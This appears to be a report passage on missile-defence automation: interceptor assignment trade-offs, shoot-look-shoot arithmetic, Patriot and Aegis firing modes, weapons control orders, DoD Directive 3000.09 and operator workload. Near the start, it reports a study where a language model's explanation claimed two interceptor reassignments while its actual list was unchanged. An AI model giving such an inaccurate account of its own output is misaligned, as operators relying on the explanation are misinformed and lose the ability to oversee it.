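Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, used a language model instead. They gave gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have far surpassed, a written description of ten interceptors and ten missiles, including their distances, speeds and previous assignments. The model returned a list of targets each time the simulation queried it. If its replies repeatedly made no sense or arrived too late, a conventional solver took over. All ten missiles were intercepted, and the conventional methods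 performed about as well.

This was a single scenario, with one interceptor for each missile and no manoeuvring. A conventional algorithm produced the first assignment, and the model had instructions to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so it could have succeeded largely by leaving a good plan alone. Autenrieb and Ostermann consider the model's written explanations an advantage. In their sample reply, however, the explanation describes reassigning two interceptors, but the accompanying list is identical to the previous one, so an operator who read only the explanation would be misinformed.

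### Values set before the attack

All of these methods rely on people to decide beforehand how much a hospital is worth compared with an airbase. In the first example, if commanders had rated the hospital 10 and the airbase 6, the second interceptor would have defended the hospital instead of the airbase. A small change in a rating can also alter the assignment. The warehouse gets an interceptor only if its rating is above 1.8. If an official lowered the rating from 2 to 1.7 during a routine review, the software would leave the warehouse undefended and fire a second interceptor at the missile heading for the hospital.

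Norkin's models also include a cost for each weapon and a maximum acceptable chance that a given target survives. If commanders allow the hospital missile no more than a 10 percent chance of getting through, it needs two interceptors, and the lowest possible expected loss rises from 3.6 to 4.44. Either the warehouse goes undefended or the airbase loses its second interceptor. If the same limit applied to all three missiles, they would need six interceptors. With only four, no plan would meet the limits, and someone would have to decide in advance which limit to relax.

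Deciding how much an interceptor is worth is also a value judgement, because it puts ammunition and damage on the same scale. If each interceptor is valued at 2.5 units, the software fires only two of the four. The other two would each prevent a loss of only 2.1 units, so the software saves them for later and lets through the missile heading for the warehouse.

In Palmas's system, the values are even harder to change. The zone values determined the penalties during training but aren't among the network's inputs, so a commander who wanted to change them would have to retrain it. Autenrieb and Ostermann's prompt rates the three defended places 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. They say that their approach needs no predefined weights, but they removed only the weights for balancing those priorities against distance and time. The model balances them itself, and nobody can look up how many seconds of urgency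 it treats as equal to a step in priority.

The standard formula treats every track on the list as hostile, so it omits the harm done by shooting down an airliner.

The choice of what to count is another value judgement. Suppose three missiles are heading for each of two hospitals, both rated 10, and any missile that gets through will destroy its target. The defenders have six interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of stopping a missile. If the software is set to stop as many missiles as possible, it assigns one interceptor to each. Each hospital then has a 34 percent chance of surviving, and the expected value saved is 6.86. If the software is set to save as much hospital value as possible, it assigns two interceptors to each missile heading for one hospital and leaves the other undefended. The defended hospital has a 75 percent chance of surviving, and the expected value saved is 7.54,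 but the other hospital is certain to be destroyed.

Hosein and Athans call this a preferential defence. It requires knowing where each missile will land, and it can save more in total by abandoning some places completely. The two hospitals have equal ratings, so the software could choose between them arbitrarily, such as by their order in a list.

Operators cannot easily make such choices well during an attack. *A multiobjective approach towards weapon assignment in a ground-based air defence environment* (Lötter and colleagues, 2013) describes them as working under severe stress and assigning weapons by "pre-specified" criteria. An operator with seven seconds can approve or reject a plan but has no time to reconsider how two hospitals were rated. Whoever approved the ratings and the formula made that choice earlier and may be held responsible for it.

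## Checking the result and re-tasking

Defenders who can see the result of one shot before firing the next can save interceptors or send them to the threats that survive.

### Firing together or one at a time

Suppose each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping a missile, and misses are independent. If the defenders fire two at once, both miss 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they stop the missile 91 percent of the time. In shoot-look-shoot, the defenders fire one interceptor, check the result, and fire another only if the missile is still coming. They still stop the missile 91 percent of the time, but they need the second interceptor only 30 percent of the time, so they use an average of 1.3 per missile instead of 2.

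| Firing plan | Chance of stopping the missile | Average interceptors used |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 1 |
| Two together | 91% | 2 |
| One, then another if needed | 91% | 1.3 |
| Three together | 97.3% | 3 |
| One, then two together if needed | 97.3% | 1.6 |

The defenders can also use the saving to protect more places. In the earlier example, missiles were heading for an airbase rated 10, a hospital rated 6 and a warehouse rated 3, and the best way to fire four interceptors at once left an expected loss of 3.6. If the defenders instead fire one interceptor at the airbase missile and one at the hospital missile, check the results, and then assign the other two to the remaining missiles, the expected loss falls to 2.2. Both first shots hit about half the time, which leaves two interceptors for the warehouse missile.

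Checking the result before firing again helps even more when misses share a cause. Suppose the track is badly wrong one time in five, so that every interceptor fired on it misses, and that interceptors otherwise hit 87.5 percent of the time. A single shot still has a 70 percent chance of hitting, but two fired together have only a 79 percent chance of at least one hit, because a bad track makes both miss. If the defenders check after the first shot and build a fresh track before the second, the chance goes back up to 91 percent.

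### The time a second shot needs

The first interceptor's flight, the assessment and the second interceptor's flight have to fit between the first launch and the last acceptable interception. For the slower cruise missile in the earlier examples, the operator had 51 seconds to approve a single shot. If the assessment takes 5 seconds, the operator has to approve the first shot within 37 seconds to leave time for a second. Each additional second of assessment shortens the time for that first decision by 1.3 seconds, because the first interceptor also has to fly farther to meet the missile. If a person needs 10 seconds to approve the second shot separately, 24 seconds remain for the first decision.

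An operator who takes 40 seconds over the first decision can therefore still fire, but can't wait for the result and fire again. One interceptor would have a 70 percent chance of success. Firing two together would restore the chance to 91 percent, but would use 0.7 more interceptors on average than firing the second only after a miss. If this happened with ten missiles, the defence would use about seven extra interceptors because of the slow approvals.

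Against the faster missile, the defenders have no time to check the result of the first shot and fire again, however quickly they get approval. Even if they fire as soon as they have a track, the first interceptor meets the missile about 2 seconds after the last moment for another launch. Firing two interceptors together is the only way to reach 91 percent, unless a more distant radar provides earlier warning.

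Attackers can deny defenders a second chance to intercept by launching missiles together. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) compares Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024. In April, about nine ballistic missiles got through. In October, Iran fired more ballistic missiles and coordinated the launches so that Israel could not reload between them, and 44 or 45 got through. In the June 2025 war, Israeli strikes on launchers kept Iran's salvos smaller and less organised, making them easier to counter.

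Slow drones give defenders far more time. For *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, Stein (2025) interviewed American personnel who took part in the April 2024 defence. Their fighters fired all their missiles within 20 minutes and passed their data to replacements. Because the drones flew no faster than a speeding car, pilots could let some go past, turn round, catch up and begin the process again.

A launcher with few missiles may not have that option. Stein describes a ground-based system at Al Tanf, a US base near where Syria, Iraq and Jordan meet. It held two missiles, and each one's chance of success was low enough that the operator had to fire both at the same drone. Reloading then took about 45 minutes.

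### When the assessment is wrong

A kill assessment can err in two ways. If the defenders judge a live missile to be destroyed, they don't fire again and it gets through. If they judge a destroyed missile to be live, they waste an interceptor. Let h be the chance of a hit, a the chance of mistaking a live missile for a destroyed one, and b the chance of the opposite mistake. With at most two shots:

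Chance of stopping the missile = h + (1 − h) × (1 − a) × h

Average interceptors used = 1 + (1 − h) × (1 − a) + h × b

If h is 0.7 and both error rates are 10 percent, the chance of stopping the missile falls from 91 to 88.9 percent, and the average number of interceptors used per missile rises from 1.3 to 1.34. Out of a hundred missiles, about two more get through, and the defenders waste seven interceptors on wreckage. Firing two interceptors together doesn't depend on an assessment, so it still stops 91 percent of missiles.

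The evidence is often ambiguous because a missile that breaks up can leave large pieces travelling along its old path, and the radar may lose the warhead among them. Suppose a live missile is twice as likely as debris to produce the radar picture seen after a shot. Three missiles in ten survive the first shot, so the odds that this one is live are 0.6 to 0.7, a probability of about 46 percent. Another interceptor would then reduce the expected loss by 3.2 if the missile is heading for the airbase, but by only 1 if it is heading for the warehouse. If commanders value an interceptor at 2.5, the software should fire again in the first case and hold fire in the second, even though the radar picture is the same.

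Defenders sometimes have good reason to shoot at debris. The Jewish Press (2025) reported that defenders in the June 2025 war had used interceptors against huge fragments falling after a first interception. Large fragments can kill people. In April 2024, according to Stein, debris fell through the routes that American fighters were using to return to base and threatened crews refuelling aircraft on the ground. An outsider who sees two interceptors go up can't tell whether defenders fired the second because the first missed, because they misjudged the result, or because they meant to hit wreckage.

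There seem to be no public figures for how often kill assessments are wrong in combat, so it is hard to say how much of the theoretical saving in interceptors from shoot-look-shoot a real defence achieves.

### Spreading fire over several rounds

With many threats, the defenders have to decide after each look how to divide the next shots. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* models this decision. The defence fires a fixed number of shots in each round, and each threat has its own difficulty, which is the chance that a single shot fails to stop it. The defenders commit all of a round's shots before learning any results. They then find out which threats have survived and divide the next round's shots among those.

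The researchers consider three objectives. One is to clear all the threats in as few rounds as possible on average, for instance because another wave is coming. Another is to maximise the chance of clearing every threat by a deadline, which suits a ship that a single missile could sink. The third is to make as many useful shots as possible before the deadline, counting a shot as wasted if another in the same round would have stopped the threat without it.

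They find that the very simple rule of dividing shots as evenly as possible among the surviving threats, regardless of how difficult each one is, does well on all three. This works because every plan needs the same number of useful shots on average, so the fastest plan is the one that wastes the fewest. If a defence never fires two shots at one threat while leaving another with none, it rarely wastes a shot until few threats remain.

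Suppose two missiles approach, each shot has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, and the defence can fire two rounds of two shots. Firing one shot at each missile and then using the second round on any survivors stops both missiles 91.6 percent of the time. Firing both first-round shots at the same missile lowers this to 87.2 percent. Firing all four shots at once, two at each missile, lowers it to 82.8 percent. Faster assessment has the same effect as dividing a large round into smaller ones, so it can improve protection without more interceptors.

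The researchers prove that spreading shots evenly is the best possible rule when all threats are equally difficult, or when the defence fires no more than two shots a round. In tests with two to seven threats and a two-round deadline, the rule's average shortfall from the best plan never exceeded 15 percent. Defenders can also use it without estimating how difficult each threat is, which they may be unable to do for an unfamiliar missile.

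Spreading shots evenly stops being the best rule when the threats differ and there are three or more shots in a round. One of the researchers' examples has three rounds of three shots, and a shot fails 90 percent of the time against the first threat, 80 percent against the second and 10 percent against the third. The best opening is two shots at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest, because the easiest will probably fall to a single shot later, while the hardest needs as many attempts as possible. But the gain is tiny. Calculated from these figures, the best plan stops all three threats 28.83 percent of the time, compared with 28.81 percent for spreading evenly and giving any spare shot to the harder threat.

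Spreading shots evenly does much worse when there are plenty of shots and some threats are much harder to stop than others. Suppose the defence has one round of ten shots against two missiles, and each shot has a 95 percent chance of stopping one missile but a 10 percent chance of stopping the other. Firing five shots at each stops both missiles 41 percent of the time. Firing one at the easier missile and nine at the harder one raises that to 58 percent.

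Concentrating on the hardest threat isn't a safe rule either. Suppose there are three shots a round, one threat that survives 80 percent of shots, and three that each survive 40 percent. The best opening is to fire once at each of the three easier threats and not at the hardest. The researchers also tested greedy rules, which take difficulty into account but look only one round ahead. In the small tests, the better rule's average clearing time was within 1 percent of the shortest possible.

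The model treats all threats as equally important, so spreading shots evenly would give a missile heading for a warehouse as many shots as one heading for a hospital. It also assumes that every assessment is correct and that the defence fires its full number of shots each round, though a commander who expects another attack tomorrow might prefer to hold some back.

### Changing targets too often

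A defence can reassign interceptor drones in flight, but each change takes time. If a drone flies towards one attacker for 10 seconds and then turns back for another in the opposite direction, it needs another 10 seconds just to return to where it started. If small changes in the tracks keep switching which attacker has priority, the drone may spend the whole attack turning round and reach neither.

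Pandey and Muniraj call these switching losses and measure them by the number of planned interceptions that reassignments cancel. Their software changes a defender's target only when the benefit passes a threshold, and then makes that defender wait before it can change again. They simulated six defenders against ten attackers, with 5,000 runs for each type of sensing.

The success rate was 99.9 percent with perfect sensing and 85.6 percent with uncertain sensing. If each of ten attackers independently has an 85.6 percent chance of being stopped, the defence stops all ten only 21 percent of the time. In a separate test with uncertain sensing, the full system kept every attacker out in 23 of 100 runs.

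That test is also the best check on whether managing the switches matters. When Pandey and Muniraj turned reassignment off, the number of runs without a breach fell only from 23 to 22, a difference far too small to be meaningful in 100 runs. When they replaced the assignment method with a greedy rule, the number fell to 7. Choosing good targets at the start therefore mattered much more than switching between them. This might not hold for slower interceptors, because the simulated defenders could fly at least three and a half times as fast as the attackers, so a wrong turn delayed them little.

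### Did poor coordination waste interceptors against Iran?

Laird (2026), in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, argues that uncoordinated batteries wasted many interceptors on the same missiles in the current war with Iran because the coalition's command systems "multiplied engagements unnecessarily". The article advocates buying more of the Integrated Battle Command System and gives no shot counts. It also says that Kuwaiti defenders fired at American F-15s and missed. If that refers to the March incident, it is wrong about the outcome, since the United States lost three aircraft.

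The defenders used a great many interceptors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, estimated that by July the United States had fired about 65 percent of its pre-war Patriot stock (Army Times, 2026). Korte (2026) gives the number left as 759 to 827.

Heavy interceptor use can occur without two batteries mistakenly firing at the same missile. Defenders generally fire two or three interceptors at each incoming missile, according to Middle East Eye. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that by 30 March, Gulf countries had used at least 2,400 interceptors against almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones. Even if none of the interceptors went to drones, that is about two per ballistic missile, the low end of normal practice. If a second battery had mistakenly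 fired two more at one missile in ten, the total would have risen by only 240, which is well within the uncertainty about how many interceptors each missile was meant to receive.

Some published totals can't show duplicates because analysts calculated them from an assumed number of shots per missile. Hvylya describes an estimate by the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann that the defence of the United Arab Emirates used about 410 interceptors in two days. Hoffmann multiplied 165 reported missiles by 2.5.

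Better figures exist for Israel. According to Pentagon assessments described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel’s missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026), US forces fired more than 200 interceptors from THAAD, a land-based system for high-altitude interception, and more than 100 from ships. Israel fired fewer than 100 of its long-range Arrow interceptors and about 90 from David's Sling, a shorter-range system. American forces engaged twice as many Iranian missiles as Israeli forces did. Officials said the two countries had agreed in advance that the American systems would engage most of the ballistic missiles. The imbalance therefore reflects a planned division of targets, although both countries could still have fired at some of the same missiles.

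Evidence from the June 2025 war supports the same conclusion. *Shielded by Fire* (2025), by JINSA, a Washington institute that supports close US–Israeli defence ties, credits much of the defence's success to improvised American-led cooperation. JINSA estimates that THAAD and Arrow destroyed 201 of Iran's 574 missiles, and that THAAD accounted for nearly half of the interceptors used. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) cites officials who put THAAD's use at more than 150. Together these figures suggest that a little over 300 interceptors were used, or about 1.5 for each missile destroyed. FPRI's own figures for THAAD, ship-launched SM-3s and Arrow-3 add up to about 360, or 1.8 for each, but its Arrow-3 figure is a low-confidence estimate from videos. Either ratio leaves little room for widespread duplication. Some of the extra shots may have followed misses, since TWZ's *150 THAAD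 Ballistic Missile Interceptors Fired By U.S. During Iran's Barrages* notes questions about how well the SM-3s worked.

Laird's argument is more plausible for the Gulf. In Breaking Defense (2026), the analyst Ali Bakir described coordination among the Gulf states as limited at best. The apparent multiple Patriot launches at Al Udeid in June 2025 may be an example, but CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* notes that the number of interceptors used is undisclosed. Stein found a similar weakness in the April 2024 defence of Israel. American commanders planned it centrally, but once the shooting started each part fought independently, and the services had no common way to share data. Stein warns that this produces poor solutions and endangers friendly aircraft, but doesn't report any duplicate shots.

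Settling the question would take a record of which launcher fired at which track, when, and whether an earlier interceptor had already hit. Outsiders don't even have consistent totals for interceptors used. The July estimate reported by Army Times is that THAAD stocks fell 38 percent, to between 234 and 278 interceptors, which implies that the United States had used roughly 140 to 170. An earlier CSIS estimate, reported by Fox News, put the number used at 190 to 290, and the Pentagon assessments put the number fired in defence of Israel alone at more than 200.

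Lack of time to check the result between shots could explain more of the interceptor consumption than poor coordination does. If every interceptor had a 70 percent chance of success and the Gulf defenders had always had time for shoot-look-shoot, firing a second interceptor only if the first missed, 1,200 missiles would have required about 1,560 interceptors instead of 2,400. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, expects low stocks to push the United States and its partners into taking more risks with interceptions. Firing one interceptor first would save ammunition, but against a missile that leaves no time for a second shot, it would lower the chance of interception from 91 percent to 70.

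## How fielded systems authorise a shot

Most of the decisions behind a launch come before the attack. Commanders decide who may authorise a shot and at which targets. The crew then operates the system in a mode that determines how much of the engagement the software may carry out alone. In some modes the operator approves each shot, and in others the operator can only stop shots that look wrong.

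### What the machine may do alone

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. It can detect fast incoming objects and fire at them without human permission, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. The crew decides whether to switch on the automatic mode, and can switch it off or order the gun to hold fire. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so asking for approval at that point would often leave no time to fire. Defense One considers a disastrous mistake possible but unlikely when the ship is in open water.

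Aegis controls a ship's longer-range missiles and gives the crew more choice. They can handle each engagement by hand, let the software prepare it but make the final decision themselves, or enter rules that let the ship fire by itself at any track that matches. An invented example is "anything faster than 250 metres a second, below 100 metres and heading for the ship from the north". The captain is responsible for these rules, and the crew can block firing altogether. The Navy doesn't publish the settings its ships use, so after an incident outsiders often can't tell how much the software was allowed to do.

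Patriot has separate settings for engagement, which can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification, which can be automatic or manual, according to a 1987 U.S. Army manual. The Army's 1997 manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, explains that the software ranks the threats and then, depending on the mode, either engages them or waits for the operator's command. The operator can override any automatic engagement.

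A crew can therefore combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. This puts a human in the loop, but the operator is approving a shot at something the software has already labelled hostile, and the approval adds little except delay if the operator never questions that label.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT course presentation, describes how one officer in a Patriot crew identifies the target and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the track information and fires the missile. According to the presentation, the officer has between 10 and 60 seconds to verify a launch and check the target's identity. The crew sets the mode, but commanders can dictate it, as the Army did in 2003 when it took Patriot off automatic fire.

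Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and normally ignores those heading for open ground. Most public descriptions say an operator approves the launch, though some mention an automatic setting, and Israel has not published manuals like the American ones. The decision not to fire can be more automatic than the decision to fire. If the software predicts that a rocket will land outside the defended area, the operator may never have to decide about it, because the people who set the area's boundaries have already made that decision.

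### Orders given before the attack

In an American-led operation, the area air defence commander sets the rules of engagement for air and missile defence across the theatre. An Army officer commands each Patriot battalion, but the area commander normally controls what it may shoot at, according to the U.S. Army (2020) air defence manual. The orders specify who may authorise an engagement and who may declare a track hostile. These may be different people.

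If the fighting intensifies during a battle, commanders may delegate this authority as far down as the leader of an Avenger team, which operates a vehicle-mounted short-range missile launcher. The team leader then doesn't have to wait for a headquarters to approve a shot, but may know much less than the headquarters about friendly flights. Commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for the result. According to the manual, the Integrated Battle Command System is also expected to let brigade headquarters take a larger part in controlling engagements.

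The main standing order is the weapons control status, which determines what a unit may fire at without further permission. American and NATO forces use three statuses.

| Status | Unknown track | Track identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Must not fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | Must not fire | Must not fire |

No weapons control status allows units to fire at a track identified as friendly. The limits in the table do not apply in self-defence or when a commander directly orders a shot. The self-defence exception is broad because it depends on what the crew believes. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 thought a missile was heading for the battery itself, so even "weapons hold" might not have prevented the launch.

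Commanders can set one status for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles. Status is also separate from mode. Under "weapons free", a crew in semi-automatic mode still has to approve each shot, but it doesn't need proof that an unknown track is hostile. Under "weapons tight", a system in automatic mode fires without approval at any track labelled hostile, including a mislabelled airliner.

Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area commander can delegate weapons control status, air defence warnings and fire control orders to lower levels. Fire control orders apply to particular engagements. "Cease fire" stops new launches at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire", the emergency version, also requires the crew to destroy missiles in flight if the system can do so. If a crew receives "cease fire" when the sender meant "hold fire", a missile already in flight may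 still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Planners prepare much of this well before an attack. They write the criteria for identifying tracks, and the overall commander ranks the places to defend and gives each a level of protection. For ballistic missiles, the levels in the Army manual run from 0 (no active defence) to 4 (almost nothing should get through).

### When the operator does nothing

Suppose the software has labelled thirty tracks hostile, of which twenty-four are attacking drones and six are friendly aircraft. The operator has time to review ten, picked at random, and judges each one correctly. On average, those ten include eight drones and two friendly aircraft, leaving sixteen drones and four friendly aircraft unreviewed.

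The operator does the same work whether the system needs approval to fire or fires unless the operator stops it. In the first case, it fires at the eight drones and lets the other 16 through. In the second, it engages all 24 drones and also the four friendly aircraft.

In this example, the veto does less harm unless losing a friendly aircraft is more than four times as bad as letting a drone through. If the raid is nearly over and the 30 tracks are 3 drones and 27 returning aircraft, the 20 unreviewed tracks would include 2 drones and 18 friendly aircraft. The veto would then do less harm only if letting a drone through were more than nine times as bad as losing an aircraft.

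The order in which the operator reviews the tracks also matters. In the first raid, the software might mark twelve tracks as doubtful, namely the six friendly aircraft and six of the drones. An operator with a veto should start with these, because the mistakes are among them, while an operator who has to approve every shot would do better to start with the clear tracks.

| Rule | Drones not engaged | Friendly aircraft fired at |
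|---|---|---|
| Approval, random order | 16 | 0 |
| Approval, clear tracks first | 14 | 0 |
| Veto, random order | 0 | 4 |
| Veto, doubtful tracks first | 0 | 1 |
| Automatic fire at clear tracks, approval for doubtful ones | 1 | 0 |

The last rule does best because it uses a different default for each group. The system fires at the eighteen clear tracks automatically, and the operator reviews ten of the twelve doubtful ones. But the rule relies completely on the tracks being sorted correctly. If two of the friendly aircraft were among the "clear" tracks, the system would fire at both without anyone reviewing them.

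A broken link has the same effect as an overloaded operator. If the link to a distant headquarters fails, a launcher that needs approval from headquarters does not fire, while one that headquarters can only veto goes on firing and nobody there can stop it.

The default also reflects what designers assumed would be in the sky. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports, citing the Army researcher John Hawley, that much of Patriot's software came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles high above the Earth. Almost everything Safeguard detected would have been hostile, and a single miss could have killed millions. Patriot kept the bias towards shooting but operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Bertuccelli asks why crews still used automatic mode when they knew the radar could show false targets, and suggests that they were weighing the loss of an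 aircrew against thousands of civilian deaths. That comparison is fair if a given alarm is equally likely to be a missile or an aircraft, but much less convincing when friendly flights outnumber missiles by thousands to one, as they did in Iraq.

### Changing mode during an attack

A crew can start in an approval mode, switch to automatic when a large raid arrives and switch back when it ends. In principle this gives them the better default at each stage, but only if they understand what switching modes will do.

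The loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in April 2003 shows how this can go wrong. According to Breaking Defense, the Army had responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting the launchers on standby but leaving the fire-control computer in automatic mode so that it could keep tracking threats. After a false report of a ballistic missile, a battalion officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", intending them to prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, and the computer fired.

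This is compatible with US Central Command's finding that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. According to Breaking Defense, the officer who released the interceptor also didn't know he was doing so. The standby setting only blocked the launchers, though it had appeared to keep a human in the loop. Once that block was gone, the system would again fire unless someone stopped it.

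An operator switching to automatic therefore has to know which launchers the order affects and which actions the computer already has pending. In the thirty-track example, switching after ten reviews could release shots at all twenty remaining tracks, including the four friendly aircraft. The operator should also know whether any friendly aircraft are due back, and by what route. Checking the flight plan takes time, so it is best done before the raid arrives.

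Switching back to approval mode doesn't recall missiles already in flight. The operator must also decide on every track the computer hasn't yet engaged, perhaps with only seconds left to fire at some of them. A crew could reduce the problem by changing the mode for one type of threat or one direction at a time, if the system allows it.

### Directive 3000.09 in late 2026

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules on autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that weapon designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon official as saying that it sets requirements for weapon systems but doesn't prohibit any particular one.

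The strictest requirement is a senior review, in which two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. One of the two under secretaries is different for the second approval. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for this purpose, even if crews normally use the semi-autonomous one.

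Many air defences are exempt from that review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" (equipment) in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The weapons must be defending installations, ships, aircraft or vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version extended the exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon need not be at the base it protects. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

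Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators. Their displays must make clear which actions the system will perform and which are left to the operator, a distinction that confused the Patriot crew in April 2003. Commanders can't use an exempt weapon for other purposes without senior review and approval, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive that senior review when there is an urgent military need.

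The exemption depends heavily on the word "supervised". The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It sets no minimum time for intervening and no limit on the number of tracks per operator. An operator with a working stop button who can review only ten of thirty tracks could count as supervising all thirty. Realistic tests ought to expose the problem, but the directive lets testers decide how large a raid to simulate. It also doesn't explain how "materiel" applies to a crewed aircraft, the kind of target Patriot hit by mistake in 2003.

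Requiring an operator's approval also does not guarantee that each target is reviewed individually. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to select the targets, but may use one decision to select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Software can then set the order and timing of the shots. If an operator approved all thirty tracks in the example as one group, the system would fire at all six friendly aircraft, two more than if the operator had a veto and reviewed ten tracks individually.

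Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies its rules on autonomous weapons. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the required review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and no new version appears to have become public since, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger such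 incidents by manipulating systems fielded too quickly.

Congress and the Pentagon have both sent mixed signals about human control of weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill, approved in committee in June 2026, that stresses human judgement and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The same month, a Pentagon official said in a statement carried by NDTV that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Taken literally, that is stricter than the directive, which allows supervised defences to fire without approval. But the military's revised targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

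Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told a conference in August 2025 that he wanted defences to identify a threat and then choose the right effector automatically. Choosing the effector automatically doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous under the directive, as long as an operator has selected the target. Defense One, however, took him to want systems that could be trusted to stop drones without human involvement.

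### Britain's wording

The Cove quotes a British Ministry of Defence publication from November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a wider policy document that calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Control" sounds more demanding than the American "judgment", but "context-appropriate" leaves similar room for interpretation. Royal Navy ships also carry Phalanx, so in practice Britain accepts that switching on and supervising an automatic gun can be enough human involvement when a missile is seconds away. The quoted wording does not make clear whether the same would be true of a network defending a whole region, whose tracks may include airliners.

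## What a person can do in the time available

How long a decision takes depends on what the operator has to do. Reacting means giving a planned response to an expected signal. Recognising means matching a situation to a familiar one, such as a drone following the route that earlier drones took. Weighing alternatives means comparing several explanations and often looking for more evidence, so it usually takes longest.

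### Reacting, recognising and weighing

In a simulated aviation task described in *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, participants took an average of 1.7 seconds to make a simple choice and got 83 percent right. An air defence operator who first has to find the right track on a crowded screen would probably need longer.

Babbitt, Seven and Muckler (1989), in *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)*, analysed 271 engagements from field trials of the Sgt York, an American anti-aircraft gun that the Pentagon later cancelled. They wrote that such systems needed a total response time of less than 10 seconds, which left time for only very simple human actions, if any. They also suspected that some of the gun's partial automation had slowed it down. Their data include only engagements in which the crew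 pulled the trigger, so they don't measure how long crews took to decide correctly not to fire.

Experienced officers assess situations and choose actions mostly by recognition. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes research into how warship captains and their tactical officers make decisions, which the US Navy began after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. The officers matched events to past experience in 87 percent of the steps they took to assess a situation, and worked out a new explanation in 12 percent. They chose 94 percent of their actions by recognising which standard tactic applied.

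Recognition depends on remembering the situation correctly, and crews in simulated missions often misremembered it. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a track throughout the exercise, regardless of new information.

Those percentages describe how officers decide but don't measure how long they take. For slower judgements, researchers often set a time limit instead of letting people finish. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on supervising drone flights, gave participants ten seconds to take in a critical situation and up to seven more to choose among the available actions. These limits don't show how long a good decision takes. Neither does the 10 to 60 seconds quoted earlier for a Patriot officer to verify a launch, which is only the time available.

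An operator has 6.7 seconds to deal with a fast cruise missile, as calculated earlier. That is enough to react and perhaps to recognise a pattern, but hardly enough to call a pilot and wait for an answer. The 51 seconds for a slower missile might allow one call. An operator facing a single drone has time for several checks, but if thirty arrive together, one operator has only 3.6 seconds for each, enough for little more than a reaction.

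### From operator to supervisor

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with air defence systems, including a study of Patriot crews for the US Army after the shootdowns of 2003. Hawley argues that automation changed the crew's job without making it easier. In automatic mode, operators mainly watch for signs that something is wrong. They have less to do from minute to minute but more indicators to monitor.

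Most of the time nothing unusual happens. An Army general asked how crews could be alert at the right moment when their work is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly alert for that long. Operators who have only been watching are also slower to notice a problem. If they have a minute to decide, they may spend much of it working out what is happening before they can intervene.

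Over time, operators who supervise automated systems lose skills they rarely use, as pilots can when they rely heavily on automated flight controls. Yet supervising often takes more expertise than operating by hand, because the operator has to understand how the software reaches its conclusions to recognise a wrong one.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training. Training concentrated on set drills that qualified soldiers to join a crew, and the Army often moved them to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He says a requirement for "positive human control" made little difference because nobody had defined it clearly, and officials could claim to meet it by having "a warm body" at the controls.

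### Why a second look did not restore control

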